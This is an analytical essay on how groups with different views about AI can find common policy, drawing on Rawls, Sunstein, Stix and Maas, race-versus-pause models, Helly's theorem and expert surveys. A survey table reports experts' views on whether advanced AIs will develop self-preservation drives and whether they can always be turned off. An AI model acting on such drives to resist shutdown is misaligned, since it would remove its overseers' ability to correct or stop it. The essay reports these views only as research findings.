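Rawls doubted that utilitarians could always belong to an overlapping consensus. If the aim is the greatest total welfare, restricting some people's liberty could turn out to be the best way to achieve it. He hoped utilitarians could still support basic rights on their own terms, as a means to the greatest welfare. This doubt complicates cooperation on AI, since Bristow and colleagues describe the alignment camp as mainly utilitarian. Members of other camps may reasonably wonder whether a utilitarian partner would keep to a rule after gaining enough influence to do more good by breaking it.

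A modus vivendi can grow into something better, and Rawls thinks religious toleration did. People first accepted it reluctantly, because the alternative was endless civil war. Most people's doctrines are fairly loose, so they could come to value tolerant institutions for their own sake without working out how those institutions fit with their other beliefs. When they noticed a conflict, many adjusted their doctrine. They also learned to trust each other by watching each other keep to the terms, and Rawls suggests it is hard to believe that people with whom you have long cooperated fairly are damned.

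But the process he describes takes generations. Anyone who thinks the decisive choices about AI will come within a few years can't rely on it, although people who work together on small projects might build some trust sooner.

Some people will also say that a question such as the salvation of a whole people is important enough to justify a fight. Rawls admits that his own side may then have to drop its neutrality and deny the claim. Someone who is certain that the entire long-term future depends on one decision about AI is in much the same position as these believers.

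Rawls's idea also differs from the search for an overlap because the search starts from the views that members actually hold. In *Justice as fairness*, Rawls (2001) refuses to construct principles of justice this way. He calls a conception "political in the wrong way" if its designers tailor it to existing doctrines or treat it as a compromise between existing interests. He would start from the idea of fair cooperation between free and equal citizens, and only then check whether the various doctrines can support the result.

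Rawls argues that because the state uses force and people can't easily leave it, its principles need a justification addressed to every citizen's reason. A coalition of people worried about AI can meet a much less demanding standard. Its members joined voluntarily and can leave, so they can start from their own lists of values. Rawls's standard becomes relevant again if they try to write rules that bind everybody else.

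### Incompletely theorized agreements

In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*, the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein (1995) studied people who have to reach a decision by a deadline. Judges on the same court, for example, may hold incompatible theories of law but still have to rule on the case in front of them. Sunstein argues that they agree on the result and a fairly narrow explanation for it, without trying to settle fundamental principles. If they can't agree on an abstraction, they move to something more specific.

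For example, three judges might agree that a company broke the law when it fired an engineer for reporting a fault. One wants to deter other companies, another thinks the engineer deserved better, and the third follows the wording of the statute. They can all sign a ruling that says employers may not dismiss people for reporting faults, even if they never agree on what law is for.

Sunstein opened his lectures *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement* with a passage from John Stuart Mill, who observed that people with different ultimate standards often agree about intermediate goals, which he called "secondary ends". Mill, a utilitarian, considered happiness too complex to pursue directly. He thought people disagree about secondary ends much less than their quarrels over the great questions suggest.

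People can also agree on an abstract principle and leave the specifics open. Sunstein (2007), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law*, calls this an incompletely theorized agreement too, and gives freedom of speech and equality under the law as examples. People writing a constitution need agreements on such principles, while people living under an existing one rely more on agreements about particular practices. Most of the Universal Declaration is abstract in this way. It gives everyone a right to life, but governments that accept this still disagree about the death penalty.

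Sunstein believes that agreements on particulars help keep a society stable and let people who disagree show one another respect. Courts are also stable because judges usually follow earlier rulings. In a comment also called *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*, Bathaee (2007) objects that the method fails where judges follow precedent only weakly and few rules limit what they may consider. A later court then has to supply the missing theory, and may supply its own. He wants courts to state exactly what they have decided, so later courts have less to fill in. This advice is even more relevant to people making agreements about AI policy, because they have no system of precedent.

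### Scholars of near-term and long-term AI risk

In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) proposed using Sunstein's idea to help two groups of AI policy scholars work together. One group concentrated on existing problems, such as biased algorithms, while the other was more concerned about what advanced AI might do later.

Stix and Maas consider several reasons for the split. People differ in how much evidence they want before they support drastic action. They also read the same evidence differently. When a present-day system fails in a strange way, some see a small version of the problem that advanced AI will pose, while others think that inference goes too far. Some also have a practical worry that future AI may differ so much from today's that policies made now will be useless.

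They think people often exaggerate these differences. Surveillance, job losses and military uses of AI are likely to get worse as AI improves, so today's problems are partly early stages of future ones. A society that handles them badly now may also be more vulnerable later.

Stix and Maas say an incompletely theorized agreement makes sense under two conditions. The theoretical dispute must be intractable, either because nobody is likely to settle it soon or because people lack the time to argue it through. The two groups must also share a practical problem that urgently needs attention. Stix and Maas thought the need was urgent because people's ideas about AI were already becoming harder to change. They also feared that if policymakers saw scholars quarrelling, they would treat the scholars as competing interest groups instead of as experts.

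Stix and Maas concede that others might dispute both judgments. Urgency is easier to argue for now than when they wrote. They cited researchers who expected AI to match humans at most tasks within five decades, whereas *AI 2027* described a transformation within a few years. If that scenario is roughly right, "long-term" no longer describes the concern well.

They suggest four areas where the two groups could agree on policies.

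The first area is the culture of AI research, especially how scientists handle work that others could misuse. Some scholars worry that criminals will exploit such work or that language models will spread misinformation, and others worry about where the open development of advanced AI could lead. Both groups could support norms that make researchers more cautious. The second area is military AI, where activists, lawyers and organisations such as the Future of Life Institute had already worked together for years.

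They also propose policies against disinformation made with AI, since a society needs reliable information to deal with any of its problems, near-term or long-term. Their last proposal is to protect people's political independence from systems that monitor and influence them without accountability. Someone concerned with the present may object to companies profiting from surveillance, while a longtermist may fear that one generation will use such technology to make its own values permanent, but both could vote for the same privacy law.

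### Do united communities have more influence?

Stix and Maas state that their proposal assumes a community influences policy significantly more when it acts as a united front. They support this assumption with three historical cases.

In the early 2000s, nanotechnology researchers quarrelled in public. Eric Drexler and the chemist Richard Smalley debated in 2003 whether machines could assemble things molecule by molecule. Stix and Maas think this debate left the public with a caricature of the field. The researchers missed a chance to interest politicians in developing the technology responsibly.

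Biologists did better in 1975, when they met at Asilomar in California to discuss recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. Some people feared the technique would create new infectious diseases. The scientists and lawyers at the meeting set shared safety standards. Stix and Maas report the view that the participants' openness stimulated public interest and gave policymakers a sound basis for discussion.

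The third case is missile defence. In the 1950s and 1960s, technical and social scientists worked together to oppose anti-ballistic missile systems, which are meant to shoot down incoming nuclear missiles. They largely agreed on concrete policy goals throughout, shaped the public debate about the ethics, and built contacts with American officials and Soviet scientists. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty.

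The claim fits two cases in which united communities succeeded and one in which a divided community failed, but three hand-picked cases would be weak evidence even if each were clear. Testing the claim properly would mean looking for united communities that failed and divided ones that succeeded. Stix and Maas mention a possible example of a united community that failed, the scientists who wanted international control of atomic weapons. The Baruch Plan failed in 1946, and Stix and Maas don't attribute this to any division among the scientists.

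The individual cases are also less clear than they look. Stix and Maas quote the researchers Kaplan and Radin as saying that the controversy over nanotechnology "influenced policy and scientific research agendas", so it did have an effect, though perhaps a bad one. For Asilomar, Stix and Maas rely partly on a retrospective by Paul Berg and Maxine Singer, who helped write the conference's summary statement and so were hardly neutral. The biologists at Asilomar could also change their own experiments, whereas most scholars of AI policy don't run the laboratories they want to change.

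The missile defence case has a different problem. The scientists came together specifically to oppose these systems, so the group never included anyone who favoured them. The case is good evidence that like-minded experts can achieve something when they organise, but weak evidence about what happens when a divided field agrees to cooperate. The scientists also had links to American policymakers and to Soviet scientists, which may have mattered more than their unity.

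It's still plausible that public quarrels make experts easier to ignore, but the case for cooperating on a shared policy doesn't depend on that. If Ana and Chloe both want whistleblower protection, two people lobbying for it are probably better than one, whether or not policymakers see them as a united community. Stix and Maas don't want the groups to merge either, and they think some diversity of views is good for a field.

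### How these agreements go wrong

Stix and Maas list three drawbacks. The first is that an agreement may suddenly break down. People who set aside their underlying dispute also leave open when their practical agreement applies. Suppose Chloe and Ana both support limits on publishing research that could be misused. A laboratory then wants to publish a method that wouldn't help criminals but would speed up work on superintelligence. Ana thinks the limits should apply, Chloe doesn't, and their agreement doesn't settle the matter. Such breakdowns are likely to happen more often the more the world changes, and they could be worst in extreme futures that nobody considered when signing.

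An agreement, which Stix and Maas call a stopgap, can also end a useful argument too early. The two groups might settle on policy X when a longer conversation would have led both to prefer policy Y. They would never find out, because the deal would give them less reason to keep talking. This is most likely if they wrongly judged the dispute to be intractable.

Finally, people may agree only on wording. Everyone can endorse the principle that AI developers "should ensure responsible AI development" without having to do anything differently. Stix and Maas call this the worst of both worlds, because the groups stop discussing their disagreements and get no policy in return.

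Their remedy is to agree on concrete policies, such as a certification scheme that requires AI products to pass specified safety tests. Such a scheme can fail, but people can tell whether it exists and whether a product has passed. The same check works for the joint statements on AI that opponents have signed since 2025.

The drawback of this remedy is that more people refuse a proposal when it is concrete. Ana, Ben, Chloe and Dev would all sign a call for responsible development, but Dev would drop out if it required outside audits. This shrinks the overlap, although the four never really agreed on audits.

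Exact terms also reduce the danger of a sudden breakdown, because members can see where their agreement ends. They don't help if members stop arguing too early. To address that, a group could set a date to reopen the question, or let some members continue the argument while the others carry out the policy.

### Principles for AI systems

The agreements so far have been about what people should do. Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at DeepMind, asked which principles AI systems themselves should follow, given that people hold different moral views. He doesn't think we should try to discover the true moral theory and build it into machines. Even someone who had found it couldn't persuade everyone else by evidence and argument alone, so building it in would force one group's values on the rest. With a very powerful technology, this could become a form of domination.

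Gabriel therefore looks for a fair way to choose principles, and he considers three options. One is Rawls's overlapping consensus. Another is to ask what people would choose if they didn't know their own beliefs or place in society. The third is to combine people's views, for instance by voting.

He wants the consensus to be global, because some societies have oppressive practices that their own members widely support, and because AI, like the internet, is hard to divide along national borders. One place to look for such a consensus is the ethical codes that companies, governments and other bodies have written for AI. A 2019 survey of 84 such documents found that they converged on five principles: transparency, justice and fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility, and privacy.

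Gabriel is cautious about this result because the people behind the codes use the same words but disagree about what the words mean, who has to follow the codes and how. Some think fairness only requires an AI system to be unbiased, while others think it also concerns who profits from the technology. A company and a trade union could both sign a promise of "fair AI" and expect different things from it, which is the vagueness that Stix and Maas warned about.

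The codes also represent a limited range of people. Corporations and private industry wrote the largest share, and few came from Africa, South and Central America or Central Asia. Gabriel concludes that it may be too early to speak of an overlapping consensus on AI. A real consensus would have to include people from many cultures and give concrete guidance. People would also have to keep supporting the principles after seeing them in practice, which a survey of newly written documents can't test.

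### Negative human rights

Gabriel considers human rights more promising because people have found justifications for them in African, Islamic, Western and Confucian thought. *Negative* rights, which protect people from interference such as torture, have wide support but give little guidance on which goals an AI system should pursue. There is more guidance in *positive* rights, which entitle people to something such as an education, but less support for them.

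*Negative Human Rights as a Basis for Long-term AI Safety and Regulation* (Bajgar and Horenovsky, 2023) proposes that every sufficiently general AI system respect a short list of negative rights, starting with those that already have wide support, such as the rights to life and property. An AI system could pursue whatever its owner wanted within these limits.

They draw on both Rawls and Sunstein to argue that nations can base the rights on religion, ethics or politics, as long as the resulting protections are the same. They admit that states don't fully agree about the rights that protect citizens from their own governments. They expect agreement on protection from machines to be easier, because even an authoritarian government doesn't want dangerous AI violating rights in its streets. This is plausible for systems that act on their own, but less so for systems that a government uses against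 its critics, because states already disagree about protecting citizens from the state.

"Everyone has the right to life" is too vague to guide a machine, so Bajgar and Horenovsky leave the details to a court. By their definition, behaviour respects human rights if a particular system of adjudication would judge that it does. AI systems would learn from past cases to predict such judgments and reject plans that a court would probably condemn.

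This gives abstract rights a definite meaning, but people still have to agree on the court. Bajgar and Horenovsky envisage an international convention that lists the protected rights. Two governments may both support a right to life but be far less willing to let the same judges interpret it. As Rawls said of rules of evidence, agreeing on principles is of little use until people also agree how to apply them.

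Uncertainty causes another difficulty. Nearly every action carries some tiny risk of killing someone, so a system that refused all such risks could never do anything. Bajgar and Horenovsky reply that the law attaches a large but finite penalty to a violation, and an AI system can include this in its calculations. If a plan would bring its owner a gain G, and there is a probability p of a violation with penalty P, the system goes ahead when

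G > p × P.

With a gain of $1 million and a penalty of $100 million, it would accept any risk below 1%. That may be reasonable for damage to property but would be absurd for a plan with a 0.5% chance of killing everyone, so the penalty would have to rise enormously with the scale of the harm. Bajgar and Horenovsky give a significant proportion of the owner's profits as an example of a very high penalty. People who agree on the right to life could still disagree about how much higher the penalty for extinction should be, especially if only some of them count the generations who would never be born.

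The most obvious objection is that an overlap like this is too small to rely on. Bajgar and Horenovsky reply that practically every country protects life, physical integrity and property to some extent, and has courts and police to define that protection precisely and enforce it.

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks humanity shares no values worth writing down. An AI system that reliably refused to kill, injure or rob people would remove much of what most people fear about AI. But the reply doesn't show that the list covers enough. Bajgar and Horenovsky present negative rights as a minimum, and expect others to add goals and further safety measures. They also set aside military AI, which Stix and Maas considered one of the four promising areas for agreement.

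They would add animals, digital minds or future generations to the list, but only once there is a consensus to protect them. So the list would protect Ana from an AI system that kills people, but not from a comfortable future in which humanity achieves very little. Ben, who fears suffering among vast numbers of new minds, would have to wait until most of the world agreed that those minds have rights.

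## When a group has an overlap at all

Bajgar and Horenovsky's list of rights is short partly because practically every government would have to accept it. A smaller group might agree on far more, or on nothing. Writing the definition of an acceptable set in symbols helps show why.

Let uᵢ(x) be how good member i considers option x, and let dᵢ be the value this member puts on the fallback. The member's acceptable set is

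Aᵢ = {x : uᵢ(x) ≥ dᵢ},

and the overlap is, as before, the intersection of all the members' sets. An option that is exactly as good as the fallback counts as acceptable.

The definition compares each member's ratings only with that member's own fallback, so nobody has to decide whether one person's 7 is worth more than another's 5. It also doesn't account for how strongly people feel, so an option that one member loves and another barely tolerates is in the overlap, just like an option they both love.

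*Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, 2026) defines acceptable sets in nearly the same way, but lets each person's threshold be any standard. This allows for someone who refuses an option on principle even though having no agreement would be worse. Such a person's threshold is higher than the value of the fallback, which makes the acceptable set smaller.

### A worse fallback makes more options acceptable

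If dᵢ falls while the ratings stay the same, every acceptable option remains acceptable, and others may become acceptable too. The overlap therefore grows or stays the same. People's beliefs about AI affect what they expect without an agreement, so a change in those beliefs can enlarge the overlap even if nobody's values change.

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, work out when a country would join an agreement on AI development that others could check through special hardware in AI chips. They give cooperation under the agreement a value of 1. The fallback is a race, with a value of

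d = U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W).

U(W) is the value of winning the race, P(doom) is the probability that the race ends in catastrophe, and P(W) is the country's chance of winning if there is no catastrophe. Losing and catastrophe both have a value of 0. The country joins if d is below 1.

Suppose a country values victory at 1.5 and has an 80% chance of winning. If it believes the chance of catastrophe is 10%, its fallback is worth 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.08, and it refuses to join. If it has the same values but believes the chance is 20%, its fallback is worth 1.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.96, and it joins.

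The result is sensitive to the assumptions. Aarne and Petrie admit that a country would probably rather be conquered by humans than destroyed by AI. If defeat is worth 0.3 instead of 0, the fallback in the second case rises to about 1.01 and the country refuses again. It would also refuse if it thought the agreement left a 10% chance of catastrophe, because the agreement would then be worth only 0.9. So greater fear of AI enlarges the overlap only if people think the proposal would reduce the danger. Someone who expects a catastrophe whatever the group does has little reason to accept an audit.

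A country's fallback also depends on what it expects its rivals to do. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that can each race towards superintelligence or pause. A state that races and wins has a 15% chance of losing control of it. If both states expect that they will race unless they reach an agreement, the model's payoffs imply that both prefer a mutual pause, however little they fear losing control. This is because racing together gives them the same odds of winning as pausing together, but adds a risk of disaster.

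But a state that expects its rival to pause anyway has a more attractive fallback, which is to race alone. It then accepts the pause only if

C ≥ [W / (1 − s)] × (1 − e^(−B)) × (1 − P) − 1.

Here C is the harm from losing control, relative to the benefit of winning safely. W runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much the loser misses out on, s is the level of safety in a race (0.85), P is the state's chance of winning if both pause, and B measures how much racing alone improves its odds. With W = 1 and B = 0.75, two equally strong states accept the pause if C is at least 0.76. If one state instead has an 80% chance of winning, it accepts at any value of C, but the weaker state accepts only if C is at least 1.81.

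The two models therefore differ on which side will refuse an agreement. Aarne and Petrie assume an agreement that is equally good for both sides, so the leader has more to give up. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a pause preserves the leader's advantage, so the state that is behind is tempted to gamble by refusing it. Negotiators would need to know whether their agreement would remove the leader's advantage or preserve it.

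The formula also gives the condition under which a state would keep to the pause while the other side complies. Below the threshold, both states can prefer a mutual pause to a mutual race and still be tempted to cheat, so an agreement in the overlap won't necessarily last.

Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived cost of losing control has been rising since 2023, citing open letters, opinion polls and new government safety institutes. Their paper has not been peer reviewed, and two of the seven researchers are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on superintelligence until it is safe. We also can't infer from public worry what value of C a government would use. Two other papers use similar reasoning. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) predicts that more countries will sign once they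 understand the risks better, and *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) assumes that states with a stronger belief in large-scale risk care less about preserving their sovereignty. Both claims are plausible but remain assumptions about how governments would respond.

### Many members, few proposals

Suppose 20 members consider 50 proposals, and each member accepts any given proposal with probability 0.9, independently of the others. The chance that all of them accept it is

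0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12,

so about 6 of the 50 proposals end up in the overlap. If the probability is 0.8, the chance falls to about 0.012, and the expected number of surviving proposals is 0.6. For a proposal to have even a 50% chance of unanimous support, each member would have to accept it with probability 0.966.

Real people's answers are correlated. If the 20 members belong to four camps of five, and everyone in a camp always gives the same answer, the chance of unanimity is 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66 and about 33 proposals survive. Adding people who think like the existing members therefore shrinks the overlap little, but adding one person with unusual views can shrink it a lot. So a hundred signatures from one camp are weaker evidence of a broad overlap than four signatures from four different camps.

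Some proposals are also easier to accept than others. If each member accepts half of the proposals with probability 0.99 and the other half with probability 0.81, the average is still 0.9, but the whole group accepts about 21 proposals, nearly all of them from the easier half. Correlation can also reduce the overlap. At an average acceptance rate of 0.9, a proposal gets two refusals on average. If every proposal gets exactly two, no matter from whom, the group has no overlap.

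A group could settle for less than unanimity. Dong and colleagues consider rules that approve an option once a fixed share of people accept it. If 20 members each accept a proposal independently with probability 0.9, about 34 of the 50 proposals would get at least 18 votes. But most of these would still have at least one refusal, so they are outside the overlap. Dong and colleagues object that a count of votes can't distinguish scattered, mild refusals from a united minority that strongly objects. They would let a minority block options in proportion to its size, so two like-minded members out of 20 could rule out roughly the tenth of the options they like least.

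### Agreement between every pair is not enough

Every pair of members may have something in common even when the whole group has nothing in common, so a group can't confirm that it has an overlap by checking its members two at a time.

Three hypothetical funders have to split one budget among AI for medicine, research on whether digital minds can suffer, and a campaign for a halt on superintelligence. The possible splits form a triangle. Each corner stands for giving all the money to one project, and every other point is some way of dividing it. The first funder refuses to fund the campaign, the second refuses to fund medicine, and the third refuses to fund research on digital minds. Each funder's acceptable set is therefore one side of the triangle.

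The first two can agree to spend everything on digital minds, and each of the other pairs can also agree on a division at a corner. But no point lies on all three sides, so the three of them can't agree on any division.

In 1913 the mathematician Eduard Helly proved a theorem about when this cannot happen. It applies to *convex* sets, which contain every point on the straight line between any two of their points. If a member's acceptable set is convex and includes both 10 and 20 weeks of safety testing, it also includes 15. *Voting in agreeable societies* (Berg, Norine and colleagues, 2008) states the theorem for n convex sets in d dimensions, with n greater than d. If every d + 1 of the sets share a point, then all n do.

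The number of dimensions is the number of quantities the group has to settle. If there is only one, such as the length of a safety test, the options lie on a line, and the whole group has an overlap if every pair of members does. The member whose acceptable range starts last and the member whose range ends first have some option in common, so the last start can't come after the first end. Everyone accepts every option between those two points.

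In two dimensions, the theorem requires every three members to share an option. The funders agree only in pairs, so they don't contradict it. Their triangle shows that agreement in pairs isn't enough in two dimensions, and *Improved Helly numbers of product sets* (2024) notes that similar shapes rule out any number smaller than d + 1 in every dimension d.

Teh and Goldberg (2026), in *Learning Lotteries with Minimal Stakeholder Violations from Membership Queries*, describe a conflict on a line. A company has two versions of a chatbot. With the strict version, 0.2% of risky prompts lead to a harmful answer, and 12% of harmless requests are turned down. For the lenient version, the figures are 1% and 2%. If the company sends a share t of conversations to the strict version, the rates become

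harmful replies: 1 − 0.8t percent
refusals: 2 + 10t percent.

A safety team that allows up to 0.5% harmful replies accepts any t of at least 0.625, and a hospital that allows up to 9% refusals accepts any t up to 0.7. They can agree on any t from 0.625 to 0.7, even though neither version alone would satisfy both. If a regulator then limits harmful replies to 0.3%, t must be at least 0.875 and the overlap disappears. The regulator's limit conflicts with the hospital's, but the safety team can still agree with either of them.

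Helly's theorem also helps locate a deadlock. If all acceptable sets are convex and there is no overlap, some d + 1 or fewer members have no option in common. Teh and Goldberg find such a subgroup by removing members one at a time for as long as the rest can't agree. So if 200 people deadlock over two numbers, at most three of them are enough to explain it. The group could talk to those members first, although other subgroups may have the same problem.

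This gets much harder when the options are packages of yes-or-no clauses. The survey *Helly's Theorem* (2015) gives 2^d, instead of d + 1, as the corresponding number for whole-number options. Ten clauses make 2¹⁰ = 1,024 packages. If each of 1,024 members refuses a different package and accepts the rest, no package is acceptable to all of them, even though any 1,023 of them can agree on one.

Overlap is easier to reach when people judge each issue separately. If a member accepts some range on each issue, and any combination within those ranges, the acceptable set is a box. Berg and colleagues point out that if every pair of boxes overlaps, the whole group does too, in any number of dimensions, because the result for a line applies to each issue in turn. This is a reason to negotiate issues separately where possible. The funders couldn't, because funding one project left less money for the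 others.

### How many members can agree on one option?

A group without an overlap may still contain a large subgroup that has one. For options on a line, Berg and colleagues prove a theorem about how large it must be. Let k and m be whole numbers, with k at least 2 and no greater than m. If among every m members some k can accept a common option, then some option is acceptable to at least

(k − 1) / (m − 1)

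of all members.

If k = 2 and m = 3, then among any three members, at least two can agree on an option. The formula gives (2 − 1)/(3 − 1) = 1/2, so at least half the group can agree on a single option.

For example, suppose five members accept the following lengths of safety test, in weeks: 1–4, 2–6, 3–8, 7–12 and 8–16. Among any three members, at least two have overlapping ranges. The first range to end is 1–4 and the last to start is 8–16, and these don't overlap. Each of the other ranges must therefore overlap with one of them, or the three together would contain no overlapping pair. Any range that overlaps with 1–4 includes 4, because no range ends sooner, and any range that overlaps with 8–16 includes 8, because none starts later. So everyone accepts 4 weeks or 8 weeks, and at least half must accept the more popular of the two. Here three of the five accept each.

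This condition guarantees an option acceptable to half the group but no more, since two equal camps with nothing in common also satisfy it. Two agreements, however, would cover everybody. *Piercing Numbers in Approval Voting* (2017) studies the "piercing number", the smallest number of options needed to give everyone an acceptable one. If the two agreements don't interfere with each other, the group could split and pursue both.

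A group can tell that the theorem applies without questioning every trio. Berg and colleagues imagine a street with 14 restaurants where each resident eats only at the five nearest home. Any three residents make 15 choices among 14 restaurants, so at least two of them must share one. By the theorem, at least half of all the residents then share a restaurant. In general, at least half the members can agree on one option if each accepts an unbroken stretch covering more than a third of the options.

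The guarantee is much stronger when k is close to m. Berg and colleagues show that if m is at most 2k − 2, some option is acceptable to all but at most m − k members, however large the group is. So if every set of ten members includes nine who can agree, all but one of the whole group can agree, whereas the general formula guarantees agreement among only 8/9 of the group. The stronger result also holds for boxes in any number of dimensions.

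For other convex sets, extra dimensions make the guarantee much weaker. Suppose that among any four members, at least three can agree. On a line, some option is then acceptable to all but one member of the group. In two dimensions, Berg and colleagues can guarantee only an option acceptable to about 9% of the group, though they suspect the true figure is higher. If only two of any three members can agree, their two-dimensional bound is zero. In that case the guarantee weakens even for boxes. *On (2,3)-agreeable Box Societies* (2009) proves that with d separate issues, some package is acceptable to at least 1/(2d) of the group, which is a quarter for two issues. The best possible guarantee for two issues can't be above 3/8, because Berg and colleagues report an example where no package does better.

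### Where the model fails

People's acceptable sets need not be convex, even on a line. A pause in AI training could cover any share of the world's AI chips, from 0% to 100%. MacAskill worried that a pause now would let less careful companies catch up. Someone who shares this worry might accept no pause or one that covers all chips, but refuse one that covers half. Suppose a second person accepts any coverage up to 50%, and a third accepts 50% or more. The first and second can agree on 0%, the second and third on 50%, and the first and third on 100%, but no figure suits all three.

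In Teh and Goldberg's example, the acceptable sets are convex because the company can mix the two chatbots, and the mixture's error rate is an average of their error rates. Few policies can be mixed like this, and even for those that can, the model leaves out people who care about both the average result and how much results vary.

People may also misreport what they accept. Suppose one member would accept 2 to 10 weeks of safety testing and prefers more, while another would accept 3 to 8 weeks and prefers less. They could agree on anything from 3 to 8 weeks. If the first claims to need at least 6, the overlap seems to be 6 to 8, which favors that member. But if the second claims to accept at most 5, they appear to have no overlap. Both may then end up with a fallback that is worse for them than any length from 3 to 8 weeks. People may also agree to something they don't accept because they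 are afraid of looking unreasonable, which makes the overlap seem larger than it is.

*Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries* (2026) describes a procedure that uses yes-or-no questions to find an option everyone accepts or prove that none exists, but the proof is unreliable if someone lies. Teh and Goldberg show that a researcher can correct random mistakes by repeating each question and taking the majority answer, but this doesn't help when a person gives the same false answer every time.

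Decision-makers often don't ask most of the people a decision affects. Teh and Goldberg prove that, with three or more alternatives, anyone who follows a fixed procedure and questions only some of the people may choose an option that everyone they didn't question rejects, even when another option would have suited everybody. A company that always consults the same large customers runs this risk. A random sample is much safer. In simulations with 500 people and three alternatives, choosing the best option for a random 120 led on average to fewer than 10 more refusals than choosing the best option for all 500.

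Finally, an overlap can contain many options, and the group's members may want different ones. The safety team and the hospital both accept sending between 62.5% and 70% of conversations to the strict chatbot, but the safety team would prefer 70% and the hospital 62.5%. The definition of an overlap gives no reason to choose either figure. Dong and colleagues leave this choice open on purpose, because in their model people first settle which options are acceptable and somebody picks one later. Economists have several rules for choosing an option, which can give different results.

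## Methods for finding what people share

The definition of an overlap assumes that a group already knows what each member accepts, but in practice somebody has to find out. Researchers have surveyed experts, had opponents analyze their dispute together, let crowds vote on short statements, and used AI to draft statements for a group to approve. None of these methods involves asking people whether they prefer an option to their fallback, so the results only approximate the overlap, sometimes poorly.

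### Surveys of experts

A survey is the cheapest method. The researcher writes statements, asks people how much they agree with each, and looks for answers that different groups share. Severin Field did this with 111 AI experts in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*.

Field started from interviews about AI risk that another researcher, Vael Gates, had held with AI experts. Claude, a language model, extracted the main objections and counterarguments from 42 of the interviews, and Field turned the top nine objections into statements for people to rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Field then emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors of papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. About 10% replied, two thirds of them academics.

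The table gives six of the nine statements, with the share of all respondents who agreed and the average rating in each group.

| Statement | Agreed | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| Some AIs, now or in future, may have a welfare we should care about | 57% | 4.29 | 3.29 | 3.21 |
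| Advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn AIs off if they behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

All three groups think researchers should be concerned about catastrophes and reject the claim that safety work wastes time. People in industry reject that claim most firmly. Field also counts a belief about AI welfare as shared, but this is doubtful because the safety researchers' average is about one point higher than those of the other two groups.

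The agreement on catastrophic risk is also weaker than 77% suggests. If the same people answered both questions, at least a fifth agreed both that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and that people overstate those risks, because 77% and 43% add up to 120%. These views are compatible, but people who hold both could easily refuse any particular safety rule. The statement that researchers should be concerned doesn't mention a rule, a cost or even a kind of catastrophe. When Field asked about misconceptions, one respondent wrote that the pressing danger was unethical corporations, not an AI destroying humanity. Somebody with that view could still agree that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

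The sample of safety researchers, the group that matters most here, is small. Every average for them is a multiple of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven rated the statements. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from the same fellowship programme as Field. People who already cared about the subject may also have been more likely to reply.

Even with a much larger survey, researchers would have trouble finding an overlap if they reported only the share of people who agreed with each statement. If 77% accept each of three proposals, the share who accept all three could be anywhere from 31% to 77%, depending on how much the groups who reject each proposal overlap. The researchers would have to report how many people gave each combination of answers.

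Field suggests that some scepticism about AI risk comes from not knowing the research. About 63% of respondents had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AIs with very different goals would all seek certain things, such as their own survival. People who knew the term better were somewhat less likely to call the risks overstated. If Field is right, sceptics and worriers should agree more once the sceptics have learned the arguments. But people may also learn the vocabulary because they are already worried. Field also had respondents read a short text on AI and rate the statements again. The ratings hardly changed, but five minutes of reading is a weak test.

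### Adversarial collaboration

The Forecasting Research Institute had already run a stronger test, using adversarial collaboration. *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience* (Mellers, Yuan and colleagues) describes adversarial collaboration as a method in which scientists who disagree design a decisive test together. Nobody can run a decisive test of whether AI will wipe out humanity, so the Institute asked opponents to look instead for an event by 2030 that would change their minds.

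*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports the results of an eight-week project, run in April and May 2023, with 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics. Nine of the sceptics were "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting world events, and two were experts in a relevant field. The worried participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject well. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant 31.

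The sceptics first read about the case for existential risk. Everyone then argued on an online forum, and every two weeks each participant had a video call with somebody from the other side, where the two had to summarise each other's views and suggest possible *cruxes*, questions whose answers would shift their estimates of the danger. They and the organisers came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes. The organisers turned 33 of these into forecasting questions that took about ten minutes each, and chose the most promising for longer study. For each crux, participants estimated how likely the event was and how likely an existential catastrophe would be if it happened.

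At the start, the median sceptic gave a 0.1% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the median worried participant gave 25%. At the end, the figures were 0.12% and 20%. Little of this small change came from the debate. Six worried participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said this was because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously.

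Rosenberg and colleagues found that the two sides could summarise each other's arguments well. That counts against Field's explanation, at least for people like these, because the sceptics had learned the case for worry and still rejected it. They expected the world to change slowly, as it usually does, and distrusted long chains of theoretical argument. The worried participants started from the fact that more intelligent species, such as humans, have often driven less intelligent ones to extinction.

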